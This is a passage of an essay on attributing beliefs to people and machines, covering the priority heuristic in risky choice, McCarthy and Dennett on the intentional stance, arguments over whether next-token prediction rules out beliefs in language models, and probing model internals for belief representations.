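Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that 80 per cent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. As with the beer and wine earlier, expected utility theory can't explain why anyone would make both choices, because the second problem is the first with each chance of winning divided by four.

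The priority heuristic predicts both choices. In the first problem, the minimum gains are 3,000 and 0, which differ by more than 400, so people take the certain gain. In the second, both minimums are 0, with probabilities of 80 and 75 per cent. That difference is too small to matter, so people choose the chance of 4,000.

Cumulative prospect theory also predicts these choices, but it assumes that people weight each gain according to its probability and add up the results. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that, across several published sets of problems, their heuristic predicted the majority choice more often than this theory did. They restricted the heuristic to gambles with similar expected values, because otherwise it would predict that people take £11 for certain over a 99 per cent chance of £100.

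If the heuristic describes the process by which people choose, they should also take longer over the second problem, which needs three comparisons, than over the first, which needs one. Brandstätter and colleagues found that people did take longer over problems that needed more comparisons. People using the heuristic can also ignore the probabilities in the first problem. In 2008 Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested predictions of this kind by hiding the amounts and probabilities in boxes that people opened with a mouse. People often went back and forth between an amount and its probability, as they might if they were weighing one by the other, and looked at information that the heuristic doesn't use.

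These findings count against the heuristic as a description of what most people do, even if it predicts their choices well. They don't show that people calculate anything like an expected utility, because there are many ways to combine an amount with a probability. The process affects what people will choose when the problem changes, so it matters even if, like Milton Friedman, we judge a theory by its predictions. If we raise the 4,000 to 5,000 in the first problem, the heuristic still predicts the certain 3,000, but someone who weighs amounts against probabilities might switch.

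On either account, people's choices depend on what they believe about the chances and on their preference for more money over less, so we can explain the choices by these attitudes without knowing which account is right. We need to know which is right only to say how strongly someone prefers 4,000 to 3,000, because the heuristic never compares the strength of preferences.

### When we already know the algorithm

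If we knew every step of a system's algorithm, we could in principle predict the system without mentioning beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979) that attributing beliefs can still be useful. He was willing to say that a thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without them, and thought that attributing beliefs helps most with systems whose structure we know poorly.

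But McCarthy also gave reasons for attributing beliefs to a program we already know. We may not know its current state, and working through its steps may take longer than predicting what it will do from its beliefs and goals. The easiest way to describe how two programs differ may also be to say that one believes something the other doesn't. All three chess machines might lose the rook in the same position because they treat an undefended square as safe. Saying that they believe the square is safe describes what the three mistakes have in common, which a description of any one algorithm would not.

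An attribution can also correct a description that looks more scientific. Dennett imagined a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If it had learned a link between a stimulus and a set of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air after we moved the bar an inch further away. We expect it to take a fifth step, because it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it. Similarly, suppose we train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then show him an illusion in which lines of equal length look unequal. He will choose the one he *believes* is longer. A complete account of the mechanism would predict this too, but a law linking his choices to the actual lengths would not.

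*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the relation between the two kinds of explanation mathematically. It considers a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist can describe the system mechanistically, by specifying its internal states and how they change, or in terms of beliefs and goals, by specifying the environment the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The second description fits if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

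Such a description always exists. McGregor and colleagues prove that any system that doesn't choose at random even has a description under which no other behaviour would be as good as its own. In this description, the system believes that doing anything other than what it does would permanently destroy its chance of success. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived maximiser. A description of this kind fits the three chess machines, a thermostat and a broken clock, so having one can't be what makes something an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a contrived description would ever be useful, but their theory doesn't yet rank descriptions.

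Their theory also shows how two sensible attributions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once. Its first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and leaving it in room X, where only action A would succeed again. Otherwise the attempt fails and leaves it in room Y, where only action B would succeed. It can't tell which room it is in. It should choose B, because if it is in X, it already has what it wanted. We could say that it is certain it is in Y, having assumed that its first attempt failed. Or we could say that it thinks it is probably in X but cares only about a first success. No behaviour could distinguish these attributions, but the algorithm might. If it calculated a probability of 0.9 for room X and used that in other decisions, we would have a reason to prefer the second attribution.

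Limits on an algorithm can change which behaviour is best. In a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a man needs the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a 1 in 4 chance of getting home. That is the best he can do, but an observer who assumed he had a normal memory would think he was driving badly. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to add a lot to their theory to account for delays and errors, which are often the best evidence about an algorithm.

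### "It only predicts the next word"

People sometimes argue that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next token (a word or part of one). *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that this argument works only if we can't accept both an explanation of the model's behavior by prediction and one by beliefs, and if the explanation by prediction is better.

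Explaining behaviour by a mechanism and explaining it by beliefs often don't compete. A neurologist can explain how a woman's arm moved when she picked up her umbrella, but it doesn't follow that she had no belief about the rain. Likewise, the fact that a model multiplies matrices doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Predicting the next word also covers many different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to produce the conclusion of an argument, and it might do so by reasoning or by having memorised the sentence.

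In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things because it helped them do so. Training a model to predict text might likewise lead it to track the truth, though the comparison doesn't show that it has.

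On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts the next word" is often a poor explanation because it fits any output the model gives. It doesn't tell us which problems the model will solve. If we suppose that the model understands what other people believe, we can predict that it will also do well on new stories about characters with false beliefs, and then test that prediction.

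The same reasoning explains when facts about an algorithm *do* count against an attribution. If we learn that a student memorised the answers to last year's arithmetic test, we stop thinking that she can do long division, because we no longer expect her to answer new questions correctly. Grzankowski and colleagues describe language models that failed a similar test. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother dies instead.

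Failures of this kind may not show that an ability is missing. People make a similar mistake when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark without noticing that it should be Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", but they received the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error had more to do with their input than with their ability to count. Here knowing the algorithm helps in the opposite way, by letting us find another cause for the error.

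Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some explanations compete. If a model outputs a description of feeling pain, the many such descriptions in its training text may fully explain the output.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can record every number that a language model calculates, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we should use this access to look for beliefs. In 2024 they thought behaviour was poor evidence about language models, because the models did little except produce text and couldn't be paid for winning a bet. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's internal numbers alone whether the sentence the model is reading is true.

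A successful probe might be detecting something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet. It should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects such as geography and medicine. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

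Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods like this can't settle what a model believes without evidence of how it behaves in many different situations. One early probe distinguished true sentences from false ones but failed when researchers added "not" to them, so it wasn't detecting truth in general. Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting what most experts believe, if that matches the truth in all the test sentences. The results also depend on which concepts researchers look for. In a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, researchers got quite different results when they looked for black and white pieces than when they looked for the pieces of the player whose turn it was.

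Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A woman planning an outdoor wedding may accept that it will rain and hire a tent, although she believes it will probably stay dry. If the tent cost ten times as much, she might stop accepting that it would rain, but her belief about the weather wouldn't change. An internal state that represented rain and guided her planning could be either a belief or an acceptance. We would have to vary the price of the tent and the evidence about the weather separately, and see what she did, to find out which it was.

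Researchers also have more behaviour to study than they once did. Developers now connect language models to search engines, email and programming tools. Smolin and Wilder could compare a model's answers about probability with its bets because the model didn't need to be paid. Even Herrmann and Levinstein's own conditions require some evidence from behaviour. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter the representation and check whether the model's answers change as they should.

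Behaviour couldn't distinguish a doctor who always reported half the probability she believed from one who reported accurately but worried more about missing an illness. If we could look inside a doctor's head and found a quantity of 0.4 whenever she reported 0.2, we would have a reason to think she was misreporting, though the quantity might instead measure how worried she was. We could check whether it rose when a test came back positive and stayed the same when the illness became easier to treat, as we would expect of a belief.
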